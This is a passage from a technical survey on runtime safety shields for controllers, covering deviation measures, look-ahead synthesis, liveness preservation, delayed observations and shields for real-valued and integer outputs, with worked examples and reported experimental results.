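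It is more reasonable to expect cooperation from the operator of the unmanned aircraft, who is not trying to defeat the shield. Suppose the aircraft is at waypoint 14 while the planner issues commands as though it were at 13. If the operator orders it to wait at 13, the shield can send it there and end the deviation. When the only rule was that the aircraft must follow the connections on the map, Humphrey and colleagues' shields could recover with the planner's help within 3 steps on a map of 8 waypoints, 5 steps on a map of 15 and 6 steps on a map of 31. Adding the rule about returning to a landing site when the battery is low raised the figure for the map of 15 to 7 steps, still with the planner's help, and the synthesis time from 12 to 690 seconds.

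An admissible shield can be larger than one with a k-stabilizing guarantee. For the bus rule about bursts of four transfers, Könighofer and colleagues built a 1-stabilizing shield with 77 logic gates and an admissible shield with 271.

### Hard constraints and look-ahead

Pandya and Wakankar express these different aims in a single framework with their tool, DCSynth. An engineer gives DCSynth a correctness requirement, which the shield's outputs must satisfy in every step, and a hard deviation constraint, which limits when the shield may deviate. The tool computes all the output choices that satisfy both, whatever inputs follow. It then keeps those with the smallest expected Hamming distance over the current step and the next $H$ steps. The engineer's order of preference breaks any remaining ties.

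The hard constraint is a formula over whether the controller satisfies the requirement in the current step and whether the shield's output differs from the controller's. The requirement is a formula about the run so far, so a controller can violate it in one step and satisfy it again in the next. For example, if the traffic rules refer only to the last two outputs, rg after gg counts as correct. The framework therefore requires no guesses about the controller's intended behavior.

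| Shield | Hard deviation constraint |
|---|---|
| Burst-error shield | None |
| $k$-shield | The shield never deviates for more than $k$ steps in a row |
| $k$-stabilizing shield | While the controller is correct, the shield deviates for at most $k$ steps in a row and never begins to deviate |
| $e,d$-shield | Any stretch of the run with at most $e$ errors contains at most $d$ deviations, and the shield never begins to deviate while the controller is correct |

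The $k$-shield usually cannot exist, because a controller that errs for more than $k$ steps in a row can force the shield to deviate for just as long. In the $k$-stabilizing constraint, $k$ does not count the step where the error occurs, so $k = 1$ there corresponds to $k = 2$ under the definition used earlier. Pandya and Wakankar introduced the $e,d$-shield, which limits both the total number of deviations and the number that occur in a row.

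The look-ahead works backwards from the end of the horizon. Let $C_n(q)$ be the expected number of signals that the shield will change over the next $n$ steps from state $q$. In outline,

$$C_0(q) = 0, \qquad C_{n+1}(q) = \frac{1}{|\Sigma|} \sum_{\sigma \in \Sigma} \; \min_{\sigma_O'} \big[\, h(\sigma_O, \sigma_O') + C_n(q') \,\big]$$

Here $\sigma$ ranges over all combinations of input and controller output, $\sigma_O$ is the controller's output in $\sigma$, $\sigma_O'$ ranges over the outputs that the mandatory constraints allow, and $q'$ is the next state. At run time, the shield releases the $\sigma_O'$ that minimizes $h(\sigma_O, \sigma_O') + C_H(q')$.

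When $H = 0$, the second term disappears, so the shield releases the allowed output nearest to the controller's output in the current step. If there is also no hard constraint, the shield is Pandya and Wakankar's simpler version of the burst-error shield.

At the traffic light, the shield replaces gg with gr (or its mirror image, rg) rather than rr, however far it looks ahead. Choosing gr immediately changes one fewer signal than choosing rr, while being in state F rather than N raises the expected future deviation by at most a quarter of a signal at any horizon. If the calculation counted deviating steps instead of signals, gr and rr would tie at $H = 0$, and the shield would choose rr at every larger $H$.

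An engineer who wants control to return after one step can instead require this with a hard constraint. An $e,d$-shield with $e = d = 1$ cannot replace gg with gr, because it would have to deviate a second time if the controller then output rg.

### Comparing the shield types

For the until-property with bound 12, DCSynth built a 14-state burst-error shield in 0.009 seconds. The shield of Wu and colleagues had 27,338 states and took 1,414.5 seconds to build. Pandya and Wakankar copied the older figures from the 2016 paper. That paper does not identify its hardware, which affects the times but not the numbers of states, so they treat the comparison of times as only indicative.

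Part of the reduction comes from DCSynth's aggressive minimization of automata. The shield also stores less because, without a hard constraint, it only has to track the state its own outputs have put the 14-state specification automaton in. For the largest set of arbiter rules in the earlier table, whose automaton has 320 states, DCSynth produced a shield with 316 states, compared with 9,174 in the 2016 paper.

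Pandya and Wakankar compared how much the shields deviate using a version of the until-property with one input, $r$, and two outputs, $p$ and $q$. After each $r$, $p$ must stay on until $q$ occurs, and $q$ must occur within five steps. A new $r$ restarts the rule.

One measure of deviation is the long-run share of steps in which the shield's output equals the controller's. Another is the worst-case latency, the largest number of consecutive steps in which the shield deviates even though the controller satisfies the requirement. The share was calculated assuming that the shield's inputs, including the controller's outputs, are uniformly random and independent of the past.

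| Shield | Share of steps without deviation | Worst-case latency |
|---|---|---|
| Burst-error, hard constraint only | 0.250 | Unbounded |
| $k$-shield, $k = 1$ or $3$ | No such shield exists | – |
| $k$-stabilizing, $k = 1$, hard constraint only | 0.714 | 1 |
| $k$-stabilizing, $k = 3$, hard constraint only | 0.598 | 3 |
| $e,d$-shield, $e = 1$, $d = 1$, hard constraint only | 0.750 | 0 |
| $e,d$-shield, $e = 1$, $d = 2$, hard constraint only | 0.718 | 1 |
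| $e,d$-shield, $e = 1$, $d = 3$, hard constraint only | 0.661 | 2 |
| All types except the $k$-shield, minimized with $H = 0$ | 0.833 | 0 |
| All types except the $k$-shield, minimized with $H = 10$ | 0.857 | 0 |

The shield in the first row matches the controller's output poorly because its specification doesn't refer to that output. It can send any safe output, so it matches both of two random signals a quarter of the time.

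The gain from look-ahead comes from one kind of repair. Suppose $r$ has just occurred and the controller sends neither $p$ nor $q$. Sending only $p$ and sending only $q$ both change one signal, so with $H = 0$ they tie, and the shield selects $p$ by the experiment's order of preference. But the rule then still requires $q$, so the shield may soon have to intervene again. With $H = 10$, the shield selects $q$, which satisfies the rule until the next $r$. If we ignore the rare cases in which the five steps run out, the shield with $H = 0$ deviates in one step out of six and the shield with $H = 10$ in one out of seven, which agrees with the measured shares.

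After minimization, the different hard constraints produced identical shields at each horizon. Pandya and Wakankar infer that minimization effectively supersedes the hard constraints, but note that no theorem guarantees this. The traffic light is a counterexample, because minimizing the number of changed signals selects gr, while the constraint $e = d = 1$ requires rr. The until-property is also an unusually easy test, since each new $r$ erases the effect of earlier errors.

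The framework is meant to protect controllers that err only sporadically, so the assumption of random inputs suits it poorly. A controller with random outputs would violate this until-property in about two steps out of seven. The measured shares are therefore weak evidence of how often a shield would agree with a good controller, and a look-ahead based on random outputs may prepare the shield for future outputs that such a controller rarely produces.

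### Trading deviation against performance

All the measures so far treat deviation as a loss. Quantitative shields, which appeared in 2019, also measure how well the whole system performs, and they may change a command that breaks no rule if the improvement is large enough. For a traffic controller, the performance cost could be the length of the queues, and the interference cost could be 1 for each changed command. The shield minimizes a weighted sum of the two long-run averages against the worst possible controller:

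$$\min_{S} \; \max_{D} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, \lambda \cdot \text{interference} + (1 - \lambda) \cdot \text{performance cost} \,\big]$$

With $\lambda = 1$, only interference counts, so the best shield never changes the controller's output. With $\lambda = 0$, interference carries no penalty, and the shield can take over from the controller completely. An engineer who trusts the controller more would therefore choose a larger $\lambda$. A rule that must never be broken still has to be a hard constraint, because a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh any finite penalty for breaking it.

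*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) computes such shields from a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to the next state with given probabilities. In the paper's running example, one controller minimizes the total waiting time in a city, and a local shield can balance the queues at its junction. *TEMPEST* (2021) describes a synthesis tool that can combine both costs into one long-run average. The tool also builds preemptive and repairing shields for safety specifications.

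In a cruise-control experiment in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), reducing a repairing shield's interventions conflicted with reducing the system's cost. The baseline shield chose uniformly at random among the possible replacements. Optimizing the replacements for few interventions reduced interventions by 15.3% but raised the cost by 3.7%. Optimizing them for low cost reduced the cost by 5.3% but raised interventions by 29.1%. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) still describes the choice of the best replacement as an open problem.

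Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, make the strength of interference adjustable while the system runs. Their shield works with a controller that gives a probability for each action. It sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero, and it gradually raises the probability of actions that the specification requires again and again. If $\mu(a)$ is the controller's probability for such an action and $c$ counts the visits since the system last took a required action, the shield first computes

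$$\mu''(a) = \mu(a) + \gamma \cdot c$$

It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, removes any action whose probability is at or below a threshold $\theta$, and rescales again. The parameter $\gamma$ sets the strength of enforcement.

Suppose a robot continues its task with probability 0.9 and goes to its charger with probability 0.1, and the specification requires repeated visits to the charger. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and a count of 3, the probability of going to the charger rises to $0.4 / 1.3$, or about 0.31. If $\theta = 0.05$, the charger becomes the only option at a count of 170. With $\gamma = 1$, this happens at a count of 17, so an operator could raise $\gamma$ when the battery is low.

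For probabilities, the Hamming distance gives way to the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$D_{TV}(\mu_1, \mu_2) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a |\mu_1(a) - \mu_2(a)|$$

In the robot example, a count of 3 with $\gamma = 0.1$ gives a distance of about 0.21. Anand and colleagues prove that, for runs of any fixed length, suitable values of $\gamma$ and $\theta$ keep every run that can still satisfy the specification almost as likely as it was without the shield. They also prove that the long-run average of the distance, weighted by a penalty for interfering in each situation, can be made as small as desired, but only if the shield never has to rule out an action, immediately or eventually. No setting of $\gamma$ can avoid the interference caused by removing an unsafe action that the controller often chooses.

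### Narrowing the choice instead

A preemptive shield has zero deviation by every measure in this section, because it removes options before the controller chooses and never changes a choice already made. The options it removes are exactly the outputs that a repairing shield would replace if the controller sent them as its first error.

Unlike a shield that repairs outputs, a preemptive shield lets the controller choose from a list of safe outputs and needs no recovery period. To compare the two shields fairly, an engineer would have to count how often the controller's preferred output is missing from the list, which requires access to the controller's preferences.

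In the cruise-control experiment, a controller with a preemptive shield had a cost 39.2% lower than the baseline repairing shield's, and well below that of every optimized version. But that controller had trained with the shield in place, so the figure combines the effects of restricting its choices and of learning under that restriction.

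## What a repair can break outside the specification

The proof behind a shield covers only the specification. A controller usually has many other good properties that nobody wrote down, and Könighofer and colleagues want a shield to retain these "as much as possible". Keeping changes to the controller's output small is meant to preserve these properties but doesn't guarantee it, because even a very small change can destroy an important one.

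### A fair arbiter that becomes unfair

The arbiter from the background section grants each of its two resources infinitely often. Its safety specification requires only that certain requests receive exactly one grant. Könighofer and colleagues consider an arbiter with a bug that makes it grant both resources whenever a request arrives, which happens every second step.

| Step | Request | Arbiter grants | Shield grants |
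|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 | Yes | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 3 | No | Nothing | Nothing |
| 4 | Yes | 1 and 2 | 2 |

The pattern repeats forever, so no client ever receives resource 1. Yet each repair changes only one signal for one step, and no safe repair could be smaller or shorter. The harm arises because the shield always breaks the tie in the same way. If the specification treats the two resources alike, a shield that alternated between them would deviate just as little and starve no client.

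This kind of starvation requires infinitely many errors. If the controller makes only finitely many errors and the shield always recovers, the shield's output matches the controller's from some step on. Whether a resource is granted infinitely often depends only on the outputs from that step on.

A single repair can break liveness properties outside the specification. Suppose the arbiter guarantees that every request for resource 1 is eventually granted. A client requests it once, the arbiter mistakenly grants both resources, and the shield cancels the grant of resource 1. The arbiter has already responded to the request, so it doesn't grant the resource again, and the client waits forever.

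### Why the shield cannot simply enforce liveness

Adding the two liveness properties to the specification would not help, because no finite trace violates them and the shield would never have a reason to act. A shield that enforces liveness must therefore intervene before anything has gone wrong, as the adjustable shield of Anand and colleagues does. Its designers could not use the usual test for unnecessary interference, which checks whether a violation could otherwise follow within a bounded number of steps, because a liveness violation never does. Their measures of interference compare probabilities instead, which assumes a controller that chooses at random. An engineer could instead set a deadline, but would then have to choose the number of steps, and the specification automaton would have to count them.

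### Preserving liveness with a Streett game

Könighofer and colleagues set a more modest goal. Their liveness-preserving shield does not make an unfair controller fair, but it must not make a fair one unfair. To build it, they replace the Büchi game for recovery with a Streett game, whose winning condition consists of pairs $\langle E_i, F_i \rangle$ of sets of states. With two pairs, the shield wins a play if

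$$\bigwedge_{i=1}^{2} \big( E_i \text{ is visited infinitely often} \;\Rightarrow\; F_i \text{ is visited infinitely often} \big)$$

One pair handles recovery. $E_1$ contains every state of the game, and $F_1$ contains the states in which the recovery flag is off. Since every infinite play visits $E_1$ infinitely often, the shield has to make sure that the flag is off infinitely often too.

The other pair handles liveness. The tool writes each liveness property as an automaton with a set $F^l_j$ of states that a run must visit infinitely often, and combines these automata into one. It then runs two copies side by side. One copy reads the controller's outputs and passes through states $q$, while the other reads the shield's outputs and passes through states $q'$. If $\inf(q)$ is the set of states that the first copy visits infinitely often, and $\inf(q')$ the same for the second, the shield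 must ensure

$$\bigwedge_j \inf(q) \cap F^l_j \neq \emptyset \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \bigwedge_j \inf(q') \cap F^l_j \neq \emptyset$$

A counter reduces each side to a single set of states. It advances when a run reaches one of the first property's states, then one of the second's, and so on, and each completed round counts as one visit to the single set. For the arbiter, the counter records which resource is due next, and a shield needs this memory to alternate.

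The formula is weaker than the paper's definition of a liveness-preserving shield. The definition requires the shield to preserve every listed liveness property that the controller satisfies, but the formula requires this only if the controller satisfies all of them. If the arbiter grants resource 1 infinitely often but not resource 2, a shield that wins the game may also starve the clients of resource 1. Giving each property its own Streett pair would close this gap but make the game harder to solve.

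With $p$ liveness properties and a combined liveness automaton of $\ell$ states, the two copies and their counters give the game up to about $\ell^2 p^2$ times as many states as the game for an ordinary shield. For the arbiter's two properties, $\ell = 4$ and $p = 2$, so the factor is at most about 64. Könighofer and colleagues' experiments do not include liveness-preserving shields, so they do not show how the method performs on a realistic specification.

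Preserving a property can also require larger deviations. Suppose the traffic light has the added property that each road gets a green light infinitely often, and the controller repeats gr, gr, gr, gr, gg forever. The controller satisfies this property, but the second road gets a green light only in the wrong output, gg. The 1-stabilizing shield replaces each gg with rr, so the second road stays red forever.

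A 2-stabilizing shield, which may deviate from the controller only in the step of the error and the next one, also fails. The first road has just had the green light, so the shield must output rr (both roads red) in the first step. If it outputs rg (green for the second road only) in the second step, it cannot copy the controller's gr (green for the first road only) in the third without breaking the rule against switching the green light directly from one road to the other.

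With $k = 3$, the shield can send rr, rg and rr before it copies gr again. The second road then gets its turn, but only because the shield overrides two correct outputs after every wrong one. An engineer who wants both fairness and quick recovery has to decide which matters more, and the safety specification does not rank them.

### A controller that is out of step with the world

A repair can also leave the controller with a false record of what has happened. In the bus-arbiter experiment described earlier, the shield cancels the miscounting arbiter's early start, but the arbiter continues as if the start had gone through. The trace in Könighofer and colleagues' paper shows how long this mismatch lasts.

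| Step | Transfers left by the specification's count | Transfers left by the arbiter's count | Start signal from arbiter | Start signal from shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | On | On |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | Off | Off |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | Off | Off |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | Off | Off |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | On | Off |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | Off | Off |
| 9 | 0 | 2 | Off | Off |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | Off | Off |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | Off | Off |

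The specification would allow a new burst in steps 8, 9 and 10, but the arbiter is waiting for the end of a burst that never began. The bus is therefore idle for three steps. If the bus is not ready in some of them, it is idle for longer, because the arbiter counts only the steps in which the bus is ready. The measures of deviation count only step 7. If the arbiter serves its clients in turn, the client whose burst the shield cancelled may also lose its place in the queue.

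The cause lies in how engineers connect the two machines. If the controller is in state $q$ and the shield in state $q'$, the combined system moves under input $\sigma_I$ to

$$\big(\, \delta(q, \sigma_I), \;\; \delta'(q', (\sigma_I, \lambda(q, \sigma_I))) \,\big)$$

where $\delta$ and $\lambda$ belong to the controller and $\delta'$ to the shield. The controller's next state depends on its current state and the input. The shield's output does not appear in that part of the formula, so the controller can learn of a correction only if the correction changes later inputs.

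*Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2021) describes monitors for the industrial computers that run pumps and centrifuges. When a monitor suppresses an action, the controller moves on as if it had acted. If the monitor instead inserts an action before the controller's own, the controller stays where it was and can still perform its action afterwards, but it has no record of the inserted one.

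In the bus example, feeding the shield's output back to the arbiter after step 7 would let it reset its count and start the new burst in step 8. The safety guarantee would still hold, because it covers every sequence of controller outputs, including those of a controller that reacts to corrections. The first repair would not disrupt the violation monitor either, because the monitor already counts the replacement among the outputs that the controller may have intended.

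A controller can use feedback about a correction only if it has an input for the correction and logic to handle it. A finished circuit has neither, and an engineer who can redesign the controller may prefer to fix the bug. Feedback also doesn't fix a persistent fault. An arbiter that grants both resources at every request will do so again even after it receives a signal that only one grant went through. Feedback is most useful for controllers that plan ahead or learn, because their later choices depend on their record of what happened.

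### Blocking under the same tests

Halting the arbiter violates every liveness property, since a stopped arbiter grants nothing. Lanotte and colleagues treat this as a failure of enforcement and require that their monitors never stop the controlled system. To meet the same requirement, *A process calculus approach to correctness enforcement of PLCs (full version)* (2020) adds a rule that lets the monitor perform a sequence of actions by itself when the controller has lost contact with the monitor. The monitor is then doing the controller's job, so it needs the same knowledge of the process that a repairing shield needs to choose a good replacement.

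A fixed default has the same effect on the faulty arbiter as the repairing shield in the first table. If the default is to grant resource 2, resource 1 is never granted. At the traffic light, the default rr keeps both roads closed for as long as the controller sends gg. The 1-stabilizing shield does the same, so repair has no advantage here.

A preemptive shield does better on both tests. It lets the arbiter choose between granting resource 1 and resource 2, so the arbiter can alternate between them under its own allocation rules. The arbiter's count also stays correct because the shield doesn't change its choice afterwards.

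Restricting the choice can still prevent the controller from reaching its goal. Suppose an aircraft must not re-enter a zone once it has left, and its only landing site is inside that zone. A preemptive shield built from this safety rule offers both "stay" and "leave", because neither violates the rule. If the operator chooses "leave", the shield omits the route to the landing site from every later list of allowed actions. The operator can then never land the aircraft, despite knowing exactly where it is.

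*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) prevents such traps by including liveness in the game that determines the allowed actions. Its specifications have the form "if the environment meets its assumptions, the system meets its guarantees", and both the assumptions and the guarantees may require things to happen infinitely often. The shield permits only actions that keep the system in the winning region of this game. In the aircraft example, it would remove "leave" while the aircraft can still land.

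Georgescu and colleagues prove that the goal remains achievable from every state the system visits under the shield, but they also state that the shield does not force the system to reach it. For example, an aircraft can circle above the landing site forever without leaving the winning region.

### Assumptions that blocking and repair share

All these guarantees depend on the specification being correct, including its assumptions about the environment. Georgescu and colleagues give the example of a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, since pumping could cause an explosion. Their specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no output satisfies both rules, so the shield can neither list a safe option nor substitute one, and its behaviour is undefined.

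The system watches for such events, pauses the controller and computes a weaker set of assumptions. If no shield exists for the new assumptions, the system also weakens the guarantees. The specification is then consistent again, but it may no longer enforce the rules the engineer considered essential.

A shield also needs correct inputs. *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (2024) explains that a filter that corrects a system's control signals can guarantee safety only while its estimate of the system's state is right. *GUARDIAN* (2026) likewise finds that manipulated perception can lead to safety violations unless engineers design the filter to handle it. Lanotte and colleagues allow for malicious software in the controller but assume that nobody tampers with the sensors or the network that carries their signals. They place the monitor on separate hardware with no internet or USB access.

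The third assumption is that the shield reads the current input and acts within the same step. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) point out in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* that real sensors and networks always add some delay. If observations arrive $\delta$ steps late, the shield has only an old state and the $\delta$ actions chosen since then, and it must pick an action that is safe in every state the system may have reached. For the small automaton with states $r_0$, $r_1$ and $r_x$, where the shield has to read the input before acting, even a one-step delay makes enforcement impossible.

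When observations are delayed, enforcement takes more computation and has to start earlier, if it is still possible. Cano Córdoba and colleagues built shields that keep a simulated car from hitting pedestrians, with time steps of half a second. Synthesis took 0.8 seconds without delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps. The longer the delay, the earlier the shield braked, because the pedestrian could have moved closer in the meantime. In a second scenario, with two cars at a junction, the shield switched on and off several times in one run because the worst case it guarded against often did not occur. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that shields placed before the controller, which restrict its choices in advance, need the same delayed-game strategy as shields placed after it.

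### Hostile inputs

Someone might also use a shield's interventions against the system it protects. In the closest published case, *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary task requests, each permissible in itself, can bring a humanoid robot into a state where its safety filter can no longer prevent a collision. They demonstrated this for seven filter algorithms in simulation and also on a physical robot.

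Those filters replace an unsafe command with the nearest one that satisfies the current step's constraints. They do not check later steps or compute a winning region, so a correction can lead towards a state where no safe command exists. A shield built from a winning region would treat the step into such a state as an error, provided its model of the robot is accurate.

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks on a car's perception and found that timely interventions helped to prevent accidents. It also concluded that engineers need to resolve conflicts between safety mechanisms. Interactions between protective layers can therefore put a system at risk.

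Nobody appears to have published a comparable analysis of hostile inputs for shields built from automata. These shields are designed for the worst possible inputs and controller outputs, so no input sequence can make them violate the specification as long as the design's assumptions hold. But an attacker who can trigger a controller's bug at will could force repeated repairs, and the resulting starved clients and lost turns would not violate the specification.

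## Repairing real-valued and timed outputs

The constructions so far choose from a finite list of outputs, such as the four colour combinations of the traffic light. A speed, a pressure or a steering angle can take infinitely many values. An engineer can still describe such a signal with Boolean signals, each recording whether a predicate such as "the speed is below 20 m/s" is true. But if a shield changes some of these Boolean signals, the system then has to find a number that matches them all, and there may not be one.

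### Corrections that no value satisfies

*Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a car engine. The output $\mu$ is the relative error of the engine's air-fuel ratio. In power mode, $|\mu|$ must stay below 0.2. After a return to normal mode, it must stay below 0.02 until the next power mode. Treating the two bounds as Boolean predicates gives four combinations, but one is impossible because $|\mu|$ cannot be below 0.02 without also being below 0.2.

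| $\lvert\mu\rvert < 0.2$ | $\lvert\mu\rvert < 0.02$ | Values of $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | Between −0.02 and 0.02 |
| True | False | At least 0.02 but below 0.2 in size |
| False | False | At least 0.2 in size |
| False | True | None |

Suppose the engine has returned to normal mode and the controller sends $\mu = 0.25$, which makes both predicates false. Normal mode requires the second predicate to be true. A Boolean shield that prefers small Hamming distances changes as few signals as possible, so it changes only that predicate. This produces the combination in the last row of the table, which is an impossible repair.

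Rejecting the impossible combination at run time and asking for another doesn't solve the problem, because the next one may also be impossible and no one can predict how many attempts the shield will need within one time step.

In their 2017 paper on safety guards, Wu and colleagues proposed shields for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. That paper explained the idea through examples and listed research challenges. The 2019 paper describes earlier work on shield synthesis as limited to Boolean signals and extends it to real-valued signals.

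### Ruling out impossible corrections in advance

The synthesis tool first collects all predicates in the specification and replaces each with a Boolean signal. It also turns time limits into predicates. If $|\mu|$ must settle within a certain interval after a mode change, the tool adds a time variable $t$ and predicates such as $t \ge \eta$, where $\eta$ is the start of the interval. It then builds and solves the Boolean safety game with the error-avoiding monitor of 2016.

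Two more automata restrict the solution. The feasibility automaton reads the shield's output and enters an infeasible state when no real values satisfy the chosen combination. The relaxation automaton reads the controller's inputs and outputs and enters an impossible state when these could not occur, for example because time would have to run backwards. The tool solves a second game in which the shield must keep the specification true and avoid infeasible combinations, unless the play has reached an impossible state.

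The tool uses a solver for linear constraints to find the contradictory combinations. It handles predicates about unrelated signals separately. When a combination has no solution, the tool extracts a smallest contradictory part and rejects every other combination that contains it.

Users can add assumptions about the environment or the controller to the relaxation automaton. This gives the shield more freedom, but makes the guarantee depend on those assumptions. In the paper's example, the impossible state has no exit, so if an event the engineer ruled out occurs, the guarantee no longer holds for the rest of the run.

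### Choosing the number

At run time, the shield converts the real signals to Boolean ones and looks up its Boolean output. If that output equals the controller's, the shield passes on the controller's number unchanged. Otherwise it computes a new one.

For $\mu = 0.25$ in normal mode, the only feasible correction makes both predicates true, so the shield can send any number between −0.02 and 0.02. An arbitrary choice could make the signal jump, so the shield first uses regression on recent values to predict the next one. Suppose the last three values it sent were 0.012, 0.010 and 0.008. A straight line through these points predicts 0.006, which satisfies both predicates, so the shield sends it.

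If the prediction fails, the solver looks for the permitted value closest to the average of the last $N$ values:

$$\min \left| v_i - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} v_{i-k} \right|$$

Suppose instead that the engine has just left power mode and the last three values were 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04. Regression predicts 0.02, which narrowly breaks the rule. The average is 0.06, so the solver should move as close to 0.02 as it can. No permitted value is the closest, because 0.02 is forbidden and there is always another number between 0.02 and any smaller value. A working shield therefore needs a small margin and might send 0.0199.

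The method favors a smooth signal over one close to the controller's current output. The permitted values closest to 0.25 are just below 0.02 in both cases. In the first case, sending one of them would more than double the signal in one step, from 0.008 to almost 0.02.

### Results for real-valued shields

Wu and colleagues tested 13 specifications from seven applications. Synthesis took 0.08 to 1.15 seconds. The table shows six of the specifications, with run times in microseconds.

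| Specification | States in specification | States in shield | Synthesis (s) | Boolean step (µs) | Successful prediction (µs) | Constraint solving (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powertrain, five rules | 23 | 158 | 1.15 | 0.8 | 245.0 | 279.8 |
| Autonomous driving, two rules | 14 | 164 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 318.3 | 202.4 |
| Cruise control, three rules | 4 | 15 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 281.7 | 431.5 |
| Quadrotor, two rules | 5 | 7 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 299.2 | 313.5 |
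| Blood glucose, one rule | 5 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 225.4 | 313.4 |
| Water tank, two rules | 6 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 295.3 | 222.1 |

A correction takes hundreds of times longer than the Boolean step, but still less than half a millisecond in every case measured. The measurements come from an ordinary computer, so they don't prove that the solver will always finish in time.

In the measurements, prediction took only about a tenth less time than solving on average and was slower for four of the 13 specifications, although according to the paper it should be much faster. The main benefit of prediction may be the smoother signal.

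In the driving simulation, a car has to stop at a junction to let another car pass. Wu and colleagues injected an unexpected acceleration at the sixth second, which would have caused a collision. The shield corrected the acceleration with values from the regression, and the car stopped.

In the engine experiment, $\mu$ is a measurement of the engine's state, so the shield changes only the value that other components receive, and the mixture in the engine remains wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the aim is to protect those components from the faulty signal. Repairing a command such as an acceleration, by contrast, changes what the machine does.

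### Integers and other data types

Rodríguez and colleagues extend shields to specifications in LTL modulo theories, a version of linear temporal logic whose basic statements can refer to integers, real numbers or other data. Their running example has an integer input $x$ and an integer output $y$:

$$G\big( (x < 10 \rightarrow X(y > 9)) \;\wedge\; (x \ge 10 \rightarrow y \le x) \big)$$

If the input $x$ is below 10, the next output $y$ must be above 9. If $x$ is at least 10, the current $y$ must not exceed $x$. Suppose the inputs are 15, 15, 7, 5, 10 and the controller sends 6, 5, 13, 16, 11. The first four outputs are correct. In the fifth step, $y$ must be above 9 because the previous input was 5, and at most 10 because the current input is 10. The shield replaces 11 with 10, the only integer that satisfies both conditions.

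The data type can determine whether a shield exists. If the second rule required $y < x$, the fifth output would have to lie strictly between 9 and 10. A real-valued shield could send 9.5, but an integer shield would have no valid output because there is no integer in that range. Rodríguez and colleagues point out that the 2019 method handles only linear constraints on real numbers, so it cannot produce a suitable shield for an integer specification.

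Their method also classifies inputs more finely. The first component, the partitioner, sorts each input by which combinations of predicates the output can still achieve. The example has three classes: $x$ below 9, $x$ equal to 9, and $x$ at least 10. The Boolean part of the shield then selects a combination achievable for that class, and a third component, the provider, finds a value that satisfies it.

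The 2019 paper instead tests whether a combination is achievable for every input. Read literally, this test rejects "$y > 9$ and $y \le x$", because no $y$ satisfies both when $x = 5$. Yet the shield needs this combination in the fifth step above. A tool that applied the test as written would find no shield, even though always sending 10 satisfies the specification.

#### Unnecessary corrections

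Rodríguez and colleagues describe two ways to build the Boolean part. One uses the whole winning region and changes an output only if it leads outside that region. The other uses a single winning strategy, which is faster to compute, but the shield then overrides any output that satisfies a different combination of predicates from the strategy's output. If the strategy is always to send 10, the shield unnecessarily overrides the controller's safe output of 6 in the first step, because 6 is not above 9.

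Simplifying the input classes has a similar effect. An $x$ below 9 allows every output option that $x = 9$ allows, plus one more, so a tool can save time by treating all inputs below 10 like 9. The shield remains sound, but when $x = 0$ and there is no obligation from the previous step, it will reject $y = 2$ even though that output breaks no rule.

The engineer can influence which replacement the solver picks by adding soft constraints, which the solver satisfies if it can. For example, a soft constraint can favor the safe value closest to the controller's output. For integers, a closest value always exists, even when the shield has several combinations to choose from. The engineer might also favor the smallest or largest safe value, using weights to set which soft constraints take priority when they conflict. The specification remains a hard constraint, so these preferences cannot make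 an output unsafe.

#### Speed and limits

On the 13 specifications from 2019, Rodríguez and colleagues report an average of 0.157 milliseconds to produce an output, against 0.557 for the older method. This comparison overstates the gain because the older figure adds together two response times that the 2019 paper gives for alternative cases, about 0.27 milliseconds for a successful prediction and 0.29 for solving. The older method's figures also match those in the 2019 paper, so the two methods probably ran on different computers. Asking for the closest safe value increased the new method's average time by less than a tenth, which may be the more useful result.

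The approach works only if an algorithm can decide the data-theory formulas that the abstraction produces. Even then, computing the full winning region may take too long, so the engineer may have to accept a shield that intervenes more than necessary.

### Proving that a safe value always exists

A solver can find a safe value only if there is one. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a shield proper if it has a safe action for every observation $o$ and every state $h$ of its own memory. Such a shield exists when

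$$\forall o \; \forall h \; \exists a : \varphi(a, o, h)$$

They check this before deployment, treating the observation and the memory as the opponent's choice and the action as the shield's.

The check may never finish if the specification can refer to earlier values without limit. Kim and colleagues avoid this for systems whose next state follows from the present state and action. For example, if a robot at position $x$ moves by $a$, its next position is $x + a$, so a rule about the next position can be rewritten as a rule about the present value of $x + a$, with no reference to the past. They prove that the check always finishes for specifications that allow this rewriting, provided the underlying theory is decidable. The rule "do not return to a region for $i$ steps" qualifies if the number of regions is finite.

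The robot experiment shows why the check is needed. Its shield prevents collisions and also forbids the robot to repeat an action in the same place within a set number of steps. Standing still would normally be a safe default, but the second rule temporarily forbids it after one use. Near an obstacle, the robot could use up its other safe actions too, leaving it with none.

Kim and colleagues divided the actions into a grid to decide which count as repeats. With a coarse grid and a memory of 100 steps, the shield ran out of safe actions in 336 of 500 episodes. With a much finer grid and the same memory, it never ran out. The finer grid still failed the formal check, because at least one situation leaves no safe action.

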